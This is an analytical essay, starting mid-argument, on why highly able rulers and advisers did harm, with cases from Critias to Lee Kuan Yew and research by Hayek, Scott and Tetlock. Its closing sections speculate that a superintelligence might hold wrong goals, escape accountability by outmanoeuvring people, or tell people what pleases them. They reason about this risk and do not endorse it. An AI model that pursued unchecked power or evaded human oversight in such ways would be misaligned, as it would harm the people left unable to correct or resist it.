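The colleagues rated how the managers behaved as leaders, and the researchers did not measure whether the cleverest managers' teams got worse results. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* reports that in earlier research, groups with more intelligent leaders had done better by objective measures. A manager with an IQ of 135 might therefore get poor ratings while her department outperformed every other in the company. Her colleagues would still have good reason to complain if she couldn't explain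 what she wanted them to do.

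## Rulers and advisers of high ability who did great harm, and some who governed well

Able people often wrote down their reasons, so documents can sometimes show why a particular clever ruler did harm, which averages over hundreds of reigns can't. The fault may lie in what they wanted, in false beliefs about how to get it, or in power that nobody could check. The best-known cases are famous partly because of how they ended, so they don't show how often ability leads to disaster.

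### Critias and the Thirty

Plato's relative Critias looked well qualified to govern. He came from one of the oldest families in Athens and had studied with Socrates. He wrote tragedies, elegies, speeches and descriptions of other cities' constitutions, and few Greek writers of his time worked in so many forms. But he was not a great thinker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critias (460—403 B.C.E.)* credits him with only one original idea, a clear distinction between perceiving with the senses and understanding with the mind.

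In 404 BC Sparta defeated Athens, and a Spartan commander frightened the assembly into handing the city to thirty men, including Critias. Livius' *Aristotle on the Thirty* reproduces an account of their rule by a member of Aristotle's school. The Thirty began moderately. They repealed some obscure laws and got rid of people who made a living from prosecuting others, which pleased the citizens. Once they had firm control, they killed at least 1,500 people. They targeted anyone who stood out for wealth, birth or character, partly out of fear and partly to take their property.

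The Thirty also needed money for the Spartan troops who protected them. According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, they agreed that each would seize a foreigner living in Athens, have him killed and confiscate his property. Theramenes, another of the Thirty, objected that the informers under the democracy had at least let their victims live. Critias told the council that changes of government always cost lives, and that he expected more enemies than usual in Athens because its people had been free for so long. He then had Theramenes dragged from an altar to his execution.

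Critias could be ingenious. When the Thirty wanted the town of Eleusis as a refuge, they told its people to register and go out one by one through a gate, where servants tied them up. Critias then made the Athenian cavalry and infantry condemn the prisoners by open vote, with armed Spartans filling half the hall. Xenophon reports that he wanted the voters to share the Thirty's hopes and fears. Critias died soon afterwards in a battle against returning exiles. A herald for the exiles claimed that the Thirty had killed about as many Athenians in eight months as the enemy had in ten years of war, though he was trying to win over the other army and may have exaggerated.

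Pownall (2012), in *Critias in Xenophon's Hellenica*, warns that this portrait of Critias is slanted because it leaves out his political ideas and makes him a typical tyrant moved by revenge and greed. She finds a programme of moderate oligarchy in the surviving fragments of his work. The Thirty may even have been deliberately copying Sparta when they limited political rights to 3,000 citizens, since Sparta had about that many full citizens. She also finds no firm evidence that the Thirty had a leader, so Critias may have been less dominant than most histories suggest.

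If she is right, Critias had a better motive than greed, but his aims were still wrong. He wanted to shut most Athenians out of politics and treated their deaths as a normal consequence. The regime's moderate start suggests that the killing grew as fewer people could resist it. Critias also thought that a man of trained and noble character was superior to any law. Socrates judged him by results. He said that a herdsman whose cattle became fewer and worse would have to admit he was a bad herdsman, and wondered why a leader who did the same to his citizens felt no shame.

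### Plato's attempt to educate a tyrant

The Thirty invited the young Plato to join them. In the seventh of his *Epistles* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1929), he recalls that he expected them to lead the city towards justice, but that they soon made the old democracy look like a golden age. The restored democracy then put Socrates to death. Plato concluded that the world's troubles would continue until philosophers ruled or rulers became philosophers. Scholars dispute whether he wrote the letter, but most historians think its author knew the events well.

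In 367 BC Dionysius II inherited power in Syracuse, the strongest Greek city in Sicily. His relative Dion, whom Plato had taught, persuaded him to send for Plato. Plato had doubts about the young man but reasoned that he could do a great deal of good by convincing just one person.

The letter describes Dionysius as naturally gifted at learning, but also says he had an extraordinary love of glory. He wanted Plato to praise him more highly than he praised Dion, yet avoided the lessons that might have earned the praise. Courtiers had told him that philosophy was Dion's trick for distracting him while Dion took the throne. Within a few months he banished Dion. He lodged Plato in the citadel, where no ship's captain would take Plato aboard without Dionysius's permission.

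Plato went back in 361 after hearing that Dionysius had made marvellous progress. He tested Dionysius by explaining how much work philosophy takes, since he thought a real student would find this exciting. According to the letter, Dionysius claimed to know the most important parts already, and later wrote a book presenting the ideas as his own. Dion invaded in 357 and drove Dionysius from the city, but some of Dion's own companions later helped to murder Dion.

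The letter blames the young man's vanity, his neglected upbringing and the slanders at court. Its author was defending Plato's decision to go to Syracuse, so he had a motive to blame the pupil rather than the plan. But Dionysius could also end any lesson he disliked, and Plato needed his permission to go home. A better pupil would have made this weakness in the plan harder to see without removing it. The letter advises Dion's friends that no city should be "enslaved to human despots but rather to laws", and calls rule by law only second best.

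### The doctors of law at Wannsee

Fifteen senior German officials met in a lakeside villa in Berlin on 20 January 1942 for the Wannsee Conference, which people often describe as the meeting at which highly educated men decided on the Holocaust. Jasch and Kreutzmüller record in *The Participants* that ten of the men had been to university and eight had doctorates. Eight of the fifteen had studied law, the usual training for senior civil servants. A doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today, and the men's degrees are evidence that they were competent but not that they were geniuses.

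The most important men at the Wannsee Conference were not the best educated. Reinhard Heydrich, who chaired the meeting, had joined the SS after failing to make a career elsewhere. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, had not finished secondary school. Adolf Eichmann, who wrote the minutes, had no degree either. The three stayed afterwards to go over the minutes.

The conference also did not decide whether to murder Europe's Jews. German units had been shooting Jews in the Soviet Union since the previous summer. In December 1941 Joseph Goebbels wrote in his diary that Hitler had told party leaders that the annihilation of the Jews must follow from the world war. The House of the Wannsee Conference, the memorial now in the villa, says the meeting was about cooperation in a deportation and murder that were already planned. The officials met for about two hours, and Heydrich wrote to them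 afterwards that the offices involved were in complete agreement.

Their training was useful in the further meetings that followed, where officials proposed to sterilise people with both Jewish and non-Jewish ancestors and discussed forcing Jews married to non-Jews to divorce. The Propaganda Ministry had reservations about compulsory divorce because it expected the Vatican to protest.

The men's goals were at fault, although they did not all want the same thing. Four had joined the Nazi Party in the 1920s, when it was far from power. Jasch and Kreutzmüller name five others who joined out of opportunism once the party was secure. Some of the fifteen seem to have wanted the Jews dead, and others may have cared more about their careers. Many Nazis also claimed to believe the falsehood that Jews had started the war, but an official who learned the truth would still have needed to care what happened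 to Jewish families. Dividing the work among several offices also let each man think of himself as carrying out only one step.

### The commanders of the Einsatzgruppen

The units already killing Jews were the Einsatzgruppen. Four of them, each with 500 to 800 members according to Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 9*, followed the German army into the Soviet Union in June 1941. Not all of their commanders had doctorates, though popular accounts often call them a group of PhDs. Franz Walter Stahlecker had a doctorate in law, and Otto Rasch had two doctorates, so Jewish Virtual Library's *The Einsatzgruppen* lists him as "Dr/Dr". The same list doesn't give the title to Otto Ohlendorf, who had studied law and economics, though some books call him a doctor. Arthur Nebe, a career detective, had no doctorate.

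For the first six to eight weeks the units mostly killed communist officials, Jewish men and Roma. From August they murdered whole Jewish communities. Earl, in *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958*, estimates that they killed about a million Jews. The four units together had only about 3,000 men, and historians now know that thousands of police and soldiers helped them.

The commanders treated the killing as a practical problem. Some had victims stand at the edge of a grave while one man shot each of them in the neck. Ohlendorf had his men fire together from a distance so that none would feel individually responsible. Even so, many of the men drank heavily and some broke down. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted a method that would be easier on the killers, and by December 1941 the units were killing people in gas vans.

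Ohlendorf told the court that his men had killed children because they would grow up to be enemies of their parents' killers. The prediction was plausible, and a more intelligent man would have found no important mistake in it unless he had also cared about the children. The Nazis' belief that every Jew was a security threat was absurd, but the main fault was in Ohlendorf's aims. His victims had no court or official to turn to. The Americans hanged him in June 1951.

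### Intelligence tests at Nuremberg

In 1945 the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 leading Nazis facing trial at Nuremberg. He published the results in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). Their average IQ was 128, which about three people in a hundred exceed. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, scored highest with 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141 and Hermann Göring 138. Julius Streicher, the publisher of a crude antisemitic newspaper, scored lowest with 106.

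These scores can't show that the Nazi leaders were geniuses, though writers sometimes cite them as proof. Gilbert used an improvised German version of an American test and left out parts, such as vocabulary, that depended on language and culture, so the comparison with Americans was rough. The scoring also allowed for age, which helped Schacht, who was 68. Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels had killed themselves by then, so nobody knows what they would have scored. Gilbert also had no comparable group of German officials who had refused to serve the regime.

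The Nuremberg defendants' intelligence scores show that intelligent men can do such things, but not what made these men do them. The judges acquitted Schacht and sentenced Seyss-Inquart, who had scored two points lower, to hang.

### The advisers who escalated the Vietnam War

Robert McNamara had taught at Harvard Business School and become president of the Ford Motor Company before he took over the American Defense Department in 1961. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had become a dean at Harvard at 34. The journalist David Halberstam, who had reported on the Vietnam War from Saigon, gave his 1972 book about such men the ironic title *The Best and the Brightest*.

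In February 1965, after an attack killed American soldiers at Pleiku, Bundy advised President Lyndon Johnson to bomb North Vietnam continuously. In his memorandum, he estimated the odds of success at between 25% and 75%. He added that the policy would be worth it even if it failed, partly because nobody could then say that the United States had not done all it could. Johnson began the bombing in March and sent combat troops. About 184,000 American soldiers were in Vietnam by the end of that year, and more than half a million in 1968. The war killed about 58,000 Americans. In 1995 the Vietnamese government estimated that it had killed about three million Vietnamese.

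Halberstam thought these men trusted their own reasoning too much and knew too little about Vietnam. He also blamed the political climate. After the communists won in China, accusations of disloyalty drove many of the State Department's best specialists on Asia out of their jobs, and presidents feared that voters would blame them for losing another country. McNamara relied heavily on figures such as the number of enemy dead, which officers had good reason to inflate.

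In his 1995 memoir *In Retrospect*, McNamara wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong". He admitted that they had underestimated nationalism, known little of the region's history and never properly debated the basic questions. But he described their error as one "not of values and intentions but of judgment and capabilities", which attributes it entirely to their beliefs.

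That is too generous. In March 1965 his own aide John McNaughton, a former Harvard law professor, set out American aims in percentages: 70% to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20% to keep the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to give the people of South Vietnam a better and freer life. If McNaughton described the policy accurately, hundreds of thousands of Vietnamese died mainly to protect America's reputation. People who knew more about Vietnam might have stayed out because they expected to lose, but they could still have had the same priorities.

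Johnson made the decisions, not his advisers. George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, repeatedly warned him that the war could not be won without unacceptable losses. Ball was a corporate lawyer with no special training in Asian affairs, so the other advisers could have reached the same conclusion. The historian Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* (1999) that Johnson had real alternatives, which several senators and allied governments had urged on him.

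Congress also had the legal power to stop Johnson and his advisers, but it depended on them for information. In August 1964 his officials reported that North Vietnam had attacked American ships twice in the Gulf of Tonkin, and only two senators then voted against giving him authority to use force. The second attack almost certainly never happened. By 1967 McNamara had come to doubt the war and told Johnson so in private, but he did not publish his full criticism until 1995.

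### The Khmer Rouge leaders who studied in Paris

Pol Pot led the communists who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. According to the historian David Chandler's biography *Brother Number One* (1992), he went to Paris in 1949 to study radio electronics, but spent much of his time on left-wing politics, failed his exams, lost his scholarship and came home without a degree. Some people think he was a brilliant student because several of the regime's leaders had studied in Paris. His deputy, Nuon Chea, had studied in Bangkok.

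Some of their colleagues were much better students. Khieu Samphan and Hou Yuon both earned doctorates in economics in Paris. In his 1959 thesis, Khieu Samphan argued that Cambodia should depend less on foreign trade and investment. Writers have described it as a blueprint for what the Khmer Rouge later did, but he recommended gradual reform and did not propose emptying the cities or abolishing money.

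After the Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh in April 1975, they marched about two million people into the countryside, including hospital patients. They closed markets, schools and temples. Their 1976 plan set a target of three tonnes of rice per hectare on average, roughly three times what Cambodian farmers had grown before the war. Local officials were afraid to admit that they had missed the target, so many of them sent the state its quota and left the people who had grown the rice to starve. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died of hunger, disease, overwork or execution, out of a population of about eight million.

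The plan relied on the false belief that revolutionary will could make up for missing tools, fertiliser and skill. An ordinary farmer could have corrected it after one harvest, but the leaders treated bad news as sabotage, and nobody could tell them they were wrong and expect to live. They also hid so thoroughly behind the name "the Organisation" that most Cambodians did not know who ruled them. Their aims were also to blame, since leaders who cared more about the evacuated families would have stopped when those families began to starve.

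The Khmer Rouge killed educated people, including some of its own members. Hou Yuon, who had a doctorate and reportedly opposed emptying the cities, disappeared in 1975. Hu Nim, the information minister, also had a doctorate, and his colleagues had him tortured and killed in 1977. Khieu Samphan kept quiet and became head of state. A court backed by the United Nations convicted him of crimes against humanity in 2014 and of genocide in 2018.

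### Eugenics and compulsory sterilisation

Francis Galton, who developed the idea of correlation that Simonton later used to study presidents, invented the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted to improve the human race by influencing who had children. Ronald Fisher, perhaps the most important statistician of the twentieth century, also supported eugenics. In the United States, the Harvard-trained biologist Charles Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office in 1910. Harry Laughlin, who ran it for him, drafted a model law for sterilising people whom officials judged unfit.

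These were distinguished scientists, but some others disagreed with them. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on heredity, left the eugenics movement in 1915 and criticised its claims about mental traits.

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. Virginia passed one in 1924, based on Laughlin's model, and its officials chose a young woman called Carrie Buck as a test case. Her foster family had sent her to an institution for the "feeble-minded" after she became pregnant, by her account because their nephew had raped her. Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of the most admired judges in American history, wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" when the Supreme Court ruled against her in 1927 by eight votes to one.

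The legal historian Paul Lombardo went through the records for *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008). He found that Buck had done normally at school and that her daughter made the honour roll before dying at eight. Buck's own lawyer was a friend of the men who wanted to sterilise her, and he hardly defended her.

American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, about a third of them in California. Germany's 1933 law, which drew on Laughlin's model, led to about 400,000 sterilisations. Sweden carried out about 63,000 between 1935 and 1975, some at the person's own request.

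Many eugenicists thought that a single recessive gene caused feeble-mindedness, so a person had to inherit two copies to be affected. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett showed that sterilisation would work very slowly even if they were right, because most copies of a rare recessive gene are in healthy people. If a fraction *q* of all copies of the gene are harmful, *q*² of the population will be affected. If no affected person has children, *q* will fall to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations.

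If one person in 100 is affected, *q* is 0.1. Reducing the proportion to one in 1,000 would take 22 generations, or more than 500 years, and reducing it to one in 10,000 would take 90. Fisher replied in 1924 that the first generation alone would reduce the number affected by about 17%, which he thought well worth having. Both men calculated correctly but disagreed about whether the result was worth the trouble. Both also relied on a theory of feeble-mindedness that turned out to be false.

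Better science eventually corrected many of the eugenicists' false beliefs. But even if their theory had been true, Carrie Buck would still have had a right not to be sterilised for the sake of future generations. The eugenicists also had to assume that low ability reduces a person's rights, which Jefferson had rejected in his letter to Grégoire.

The scientists also could not pass laws, so a lot depended on whether legislators and judges resisted them. New Jersey's highest court struck down a sterilisation law in 1913. In Britain, where Galton had started the movement, Parliament voted in 1931 against allowing even voluntary sterilisation.

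### Marcus Aurelius and his successor

Marcus Aurelius, who ruled the Roman Empire from 161 to 180, is the usual example of a philosopher who governed well. He studied rhetoric, law and Stoic philosophy from boyhood. In the private notes now called the *Meditations*, he mostly reminded himself of what earlier Stoics had taught, so they show more self-discipline than originality. He told himself not to hope for Plato's republic and to be content with the smallest step forward.

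The historian Cassius Dio reports that Marcus Aurelius spent up to eleven or twelve days hearing a single case. He shared the throne with his adoptive brother Lucius Verus, though he could have ruled alone. He dealt with a severe epidemic and invasions across the Danube. When one of his generals rebelled in 175, he spared most of the man's supporters. He also ruled in favour of slaves whose owners' heirs were trying to withhold the freedom the owners had promised.

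Dio was a senator, and Marcus treated senators well. Other people had less reason to praise him. Marcus kept slavery, and his officials in Lyon killed a group of Christians in about 177. Dio himself reports that Marcus wanted to exterminate the Iazyges, a people who lived beyond the Danube. He governed well by the standards of Roman emperors, who had almost unlimited power and had often used it much worse. This was largely because of his aims, since he seems to have sincerely wanted to do his duty.

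Marcus Aurelius's choice of successor did great harm. In 177 he made his fifteen-year-old son Commodus co-emperor. None of the four emperors before him had a living son to inherit the throne, though popular histories accuse Marcus of abandoning a tradition in which each emperor adopted the best man available.

Commodus ruled alone from the age of eighteen. He executed many senators, neglected the government and fought as a gladiator. Conspirators had him strangled on the last day of 192, and a civil war followed. Dio, who lived through this, thought Commodus was simple-minded and easily led rather than wicked by nature. He wrote that history fell from a kingdom of gold to one of iron and rust when Marcus died.

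Marcus may have been blind to his son's faults, but he may also have had no safe alternative to making him emperor. If he had chosen someone else, the new emperor's enemies would have rallied around Commodus, giving the new emperor a strong reason to kill him. Rome had no accepted way to choose the ablest successor or to remove a bad emperor peacefully. Commodus, who lacked his father's restraint, inherited all of his father's power.

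### Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore

Lee Kuan Yew came top in his school-leaving exams among all the candidates in Singapore and Malaya, and later took first-class honours in law at Cambridge. He was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. According to the World Bank, output per person rose from about $430 in 1960 to nearly $12,000 in 1990. American prices rose more than fourfold over those years, so the real gain was roughly sixfold, but few countries have ever done as well for so long. The government moved most of the population into decent public housing, and far fewer babies died.

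Singapore had been one of Asia's great ports for a century and was already richer than most of its neighbours when Lee took office, though admirers often say that he turned a fishing village into a modern city. He also had excellent colleagues, such as the economist Goh Keng Swee, who designed much of the industrial policy. Hong Kong, run by British colonial officials, had about the same income level as Singapore in 1960 and was slightly richer by 1990. In *A Tale of Two Cities* (1992), the economist Alwyn Young found that almost all of Singapore's growth came from working and investing more rather than from becoming more efficient, though later researchers have disputed his figures.

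Some of Lee Kuan Yew's aims were good. He wanted Singaporeans to be prosperous, healthy and safe from ethnic violence, and his government was remarkably free of corruption. It also tested its economic beliefs against results. Foreign companies could leave if its policies failed, and it copied what worked elsewhere.

Lee was much less willing to let Singaporeans disagree with him. In February 1963 the authorities arrested more than a hundred left-wing politicians, trade unionists and others and held them without trial. The government called them a communist threat, and historians still disagree about how real that threat was. Chia Thye Poh, an opposition politician arrested in 1966, was detained for 23 years without trial. Lee's party held every seat in parliament from 1968 to 1981, and he sued opponents for defamation. In 1987 he defended his interference in people's private lives by saying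 that the government decided what was right, "never mind what the people think".

Some of this may have helped the economy by keeping strikes rare and policy steady, but it is hard to believe that Singapore's growth required detaining Chia for 23 years. Even if it did, he would still have had grounds for complaint, whatever new flats his neighbours gained.

Singaporeans still had the vote, and they used it against one of Lee's worst ideas. He believed that intelligence was mostly inherited, and in 1983 he warned that the country's talent would decline because women with degrees were having too few children. His government gave the children of graduate mothers priority at good schools if the family had at least three children. It also offered 10,000 Singapore dollars to poor women with little education who agreed to sterilisation after one or two children. Many graduate women were as angry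 as anyone else. In the December 1984 election, the ruling party's share of the vote fell by nearly 13 percentage points, and the government withdrew the school scheme the following year.

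## Why able rulers fail, and whether the record applies to a superhuman mind

The simplest reason able rulers do harm is that ability is as useful for bad ends as for good ones. Critias got the people of Eleusis out of their town with his trick at the gate. The SS looked for and found a method of killing that was easier on its own men.

This can't explain every case. The Khmer Rouge wanted three tonnes of rice per hectare and didn't get it, and Robert McNamara wanted to win the Vietnam War and failed. When able people fail at their own aims, the fault must lie partly in what they know, how they reason or how they find out about mistakes.

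### Knowledge that no planner has

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known explanation in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But running an economy also takes knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Thousands of people each have some of this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. A central planner sees only statistics, which lump together things whose differences may matter a great deal to the decision.

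Hayek thought that prices solve much of this problem, and used tin as his example. Suppose a mine closes and tin becomes more expensive. A food company that can switch to glass jars will do so, while a maker of solder with no good substitute will pay the higher price. Neither needs to know that the mine has closed or tell anyone about its business. A planner would have to ask both firms how much tin they could spare, and both would have a reason to say none.

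Hayek's argument is weaker against planning for a single urgent goal. In the First World War, Walther Rathenau's planning of raw materials helped Germany to supply its armies long after most observers expected it to collapse. Prices also don't reflect the needs of people who have no money. So Hayek gives a strong reason against running a whole economy from one office, but a much weaker one against a government building sewers or vaccinating children.

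### Plans that nobody could stop

The political scientist James C. Scott collected failures of central planning in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complains that its main arguments are Hayek's and that Scott hardly acknowledges this. But Scott pays more attention to politics. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he blames many of the worst disasters on a combination of three things:

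- a faith that experts can redesign society scientifically, which he calls high modernism
- a state that uses its power without restraint
- a society too weak to resist

*High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes a passage in which he adds a fourth, the simplified records and maps that make a society "legible" to officials. His list of leading high modernists includes Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier and McNamara.

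Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanzania, shows that ability and good aims are not enough. He translated Shakespeare into Swahili. He wanted farmers to have schools, hospitals and clean water, and thought this was impossible while they lived scattered across the countryside. Between 1973 and 1976 his government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages. Many of them ended up on poor soil, or too far from their fields to protect the crops from pests. Crowding people and animals together encouraged cholera and livestock diseases.

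*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets*, on the Progress Forum, compares Scott's list to blaming a wildfire on undergrowth, drought, wind and a committed arsonist. The critic thinks that authoritarianism is the arsonist and that expert schemes often work. Norman Borlaug's Green Revolution, for example, used Western science to raise farm output enormously. Scott accepts that everyone now benefits from such schemes, and that popular prejudice often obstructed doctors who could have saved millions of lives.

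This objection is mostly right, but the damage in Scott's opening example did not require a dictator. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce and pine and cleared away the undergrowth. Their profits rose for about a century, but then the soil deteriorated, and storms and pests destroyed trees that were all the same age and species. Overconfident simplification was enough to cause this damage. Unchecked power makes such mistakes worse because a government can keep enforcing a plan after the people living under it have seen that it is failing.

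Scott considers working representative institutions the most important barrier to these schemes. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's argument that rulers don't go hungry in a famine, but a free press and elections give them a reason to prevent one. This fits the finding that a king's ability mattered less where other people could stop him.

### How well experts foresee events

Rulers and their advisers also have to predict what their policies will do. Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to forecast events. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives a total of 82,361 forecasts, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives about 28,000. Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the larger figure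 probably counts the probability given to each one as a separate forecast.

A question might ask whether a government would strengthen, keep or lose its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each one was. Tetlock then checked whether events that experts rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time, and whether the high ratings went to the events that actually happened. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes the method and several of these results:

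| Compared with | How the experts did |
|---|---|
| Giving every outcome an equal chance | Slightly better |
| Berkeley undergraduates | Much better |
| Well-informed non-experts | About the same |
| A rule that recent trends will continue | Slightly worse |
| More sophisticated statistical models | Much worse |

The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

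Qualifications and access to secret information made no difference to accuracy, but the way experts thought did. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who combined many ideas. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them.

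The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had asked hard questions and let the experts choose only among plausible answers. If Tetlock had asked whether the economy would grow by a million per cent next year, the experts would have easily beaten random guessing. This is a fair reply to the comparison with guessing, but it doesn't explain why a simple rule did better than the experts. Tetlock also did not measure the experts' intelligence. Nearly all of them were highly educated, so the study can't show how a very intelligent forecaster would compare with an average one. In later tournaments for American intelligence agencies, he found that it was possible to identify and train better forecasters.

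### Whether clever people only argue better

A ruler could also use his intelligence to defend what he already believes. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. They measured how well people reasoned with numbers, then gave them made-up results to interpret. Some people saw results for a skin cream, and others saw results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One version of the handgun results looked like this:

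| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Cities with the ban did better, since crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of cities without it. The ban looks harmful at first glance because crime rose in more than twice as many cities with it as without it. Another group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the ban look good at first glance and bad when the percentages were compared.

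Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the ban. Numeracy helped liberals when the correct answer favoured gun control, but made little difference when it didn't, and the reverse was true of conservatives. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people did the harder calculation mainly when the easy answer was unwelcome. They thought this made sense for an individual, since one voter's mistake about guns doesn't change policy, but he could lose his friends' trust by disagreeing with them.

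Later attempts to replicate the result have mostly contradicted the idea that numerate people are more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 people on five political issues. People were about nine percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their side, but numeracy improved their accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

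Other results are mixed. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, found no such effect when they grouped 1,000 people by political identity, but found one when they used people's earlier opinions about gun control. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, reproduced the effect among 746 Western Europeans, but did not find that the most numerate were more polarised. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were less lopsided in judging two made-up studies, but the evidence on whether they favoured their own side more was inconclusive.

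In emails that Gelman (2018) published in *Dan Kahan tells this story*, Kahan objected to some claims of failed replication because the studies differed from his in size and in the people they tested. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and his colleagues used a representative sample twice as large as the original and agreed with one of the original researchers that it was suitable.

Numerate people therefore seem to be biased about politics, but probably no more than other people. The experiments also measured only one kind of reasoning, in people who had little to lose by being wrong. They can't show what happens to a president whose staff want to please him.

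### What a list of disasters can prove

In *Sometimes, smart people make the worst leaders*, Steve Davies, a historian at the British think tank the Institute of Economic Affairs, adds that clever people are prone to hubris and, when they work together, to groupthink. He cites McNamara's advisers and claims that intelligent people generally make no better decisions than anyone else.

Examples can't support a claim like Davies's. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rulers were brilliant, and that 10% of the brilliant ones and 20% of the others did great harm. A historian could fill a book with the 20 brilliant rulers who did great harm, although brilliant rulers were half as likely as the others to do it. To discover this, he would also need to count the 180 brilliant rulers who didn't do great harm and the 800 others, 160 of whom did. Davies's claim also conflicts with the evidence from inbred kings,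 whose states did worse than those of abler rulers.

Less able rulers have also done terrible harm. Commodus helped bring on a civil war. Pol Pot, who failed his exams in Paris, is another example. Idi Amin, who had very little schooling, ruled Uganda from 1971 to 1979, and his regime killed between 100,000 and 500,000 people by the usual estimates.

Even these comparisons are rough, because hardly anyone measured rulers' intelligence while they were alive, and a lack of schooling doesn't show that Amin was unintelligent. Historians' judgements of ability also depend on how each reign ended.

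Davies answers the charge of hindsight by pointing out that there were often people at the time who saw that a policy was foolish. This is true of Vietnam, where George Ball gave good reasons for his warnings. But almost every policy has opponents, and people remember the ones who turned out to be right. The famous cases can show that high ability doesn't prevent disaster, and sometimes how a particular disaster happened, but they can't show that ability makes disaster more likely.

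### Which failings a superhuman mind would share

A superintelligence might lack some of these faults. It need not be vain, as Dionysius was, or too busy to read a report. It could change its mind as much as new evidence required. It might also have no friends whose trust it would lose by admitting that a gun law worked, although a system trained to please people would face a similar temptation.

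Dispersed knowledge would probably be less of an obstacle too. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might reach the same solution as the market, though he called this "just conceptually possible". A superintelligence could talk to every farmer in a country on the same morning. But farmers might lie to it about their harvests, as Cambodian officials did to their superiors. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until people have to choose. A woman may not know how much pay she would give up for a shorter commute until somebody offers her a job near home.

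A superhuman mind could leave such choices to the people concerned and use prices to coordinate them. Otherwise it would need to watch everybody closely, and the information it gathered would give it more power over them.

Greater intelligence would improve forecasts, but perhaps not by much in some areas. Gardner and Tetlock compare politics to the weather, in which small differences can have large effects. If errors in measuring the atmosphere doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Politics may be similar, since one Tunisian fruit seller's protest set off revolutions across the Arab world in 2011. A ruler could make people more predictable by controlling them, but this would take away their freedom.

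A superhuman mind could still have the wrong goals, since intelligence doesn't guarantee good ones, and its greater ability would let it do more harm in pursuing them. In Tanzania, farmers fled, smuggled and dragged their feet, and the state was too weak to stop them all. According to DeLong's account of Scott's book, this made the scheme less destructive than it could have been. A more capable government with the same plan would have left the farmers fewer ways to escape it.

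Lack of accountability would remain as well, because people would find it harder to check or resist a ruler that could outmanoeuvre them.

All these comparisons rely on a very narrow range of minds. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimated that a king one standard deviation abler than another increased his state's territory by 16%. Compounded over ten standard deviations, this would more than quadruple the territory in a single reign. Antonakis, House and Simonton found that managers' ratings began to fall above an IQ of about 120. If the fall continued indefinitely, a superintelligence would be rated below every human manager. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because the data stop far short of superhuman intelligence. The human record therefore gives little reason to expect either wonderful or terrible government from intelligence far above ours.

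### Whether intelligence brings power

A superintelligence would need power to rule, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 that intelligence brings less power than people assume. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Somebody pointed out that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel realized that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

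The definition can still hold if it compares minds with the same resources. Trump became far more powerful on the day he first took office, but he was no more intelligent than the day before. Patel still explains that power well. He thinks it comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate, and he notes that physicists don't run the world.

He adds that intelligence may do more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is related only modestly to a person's income but strongly to how well a country does. This comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it sounds, because good food and schooling raise both test scores and incomes. Patel expects automated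 firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outwit humanity.

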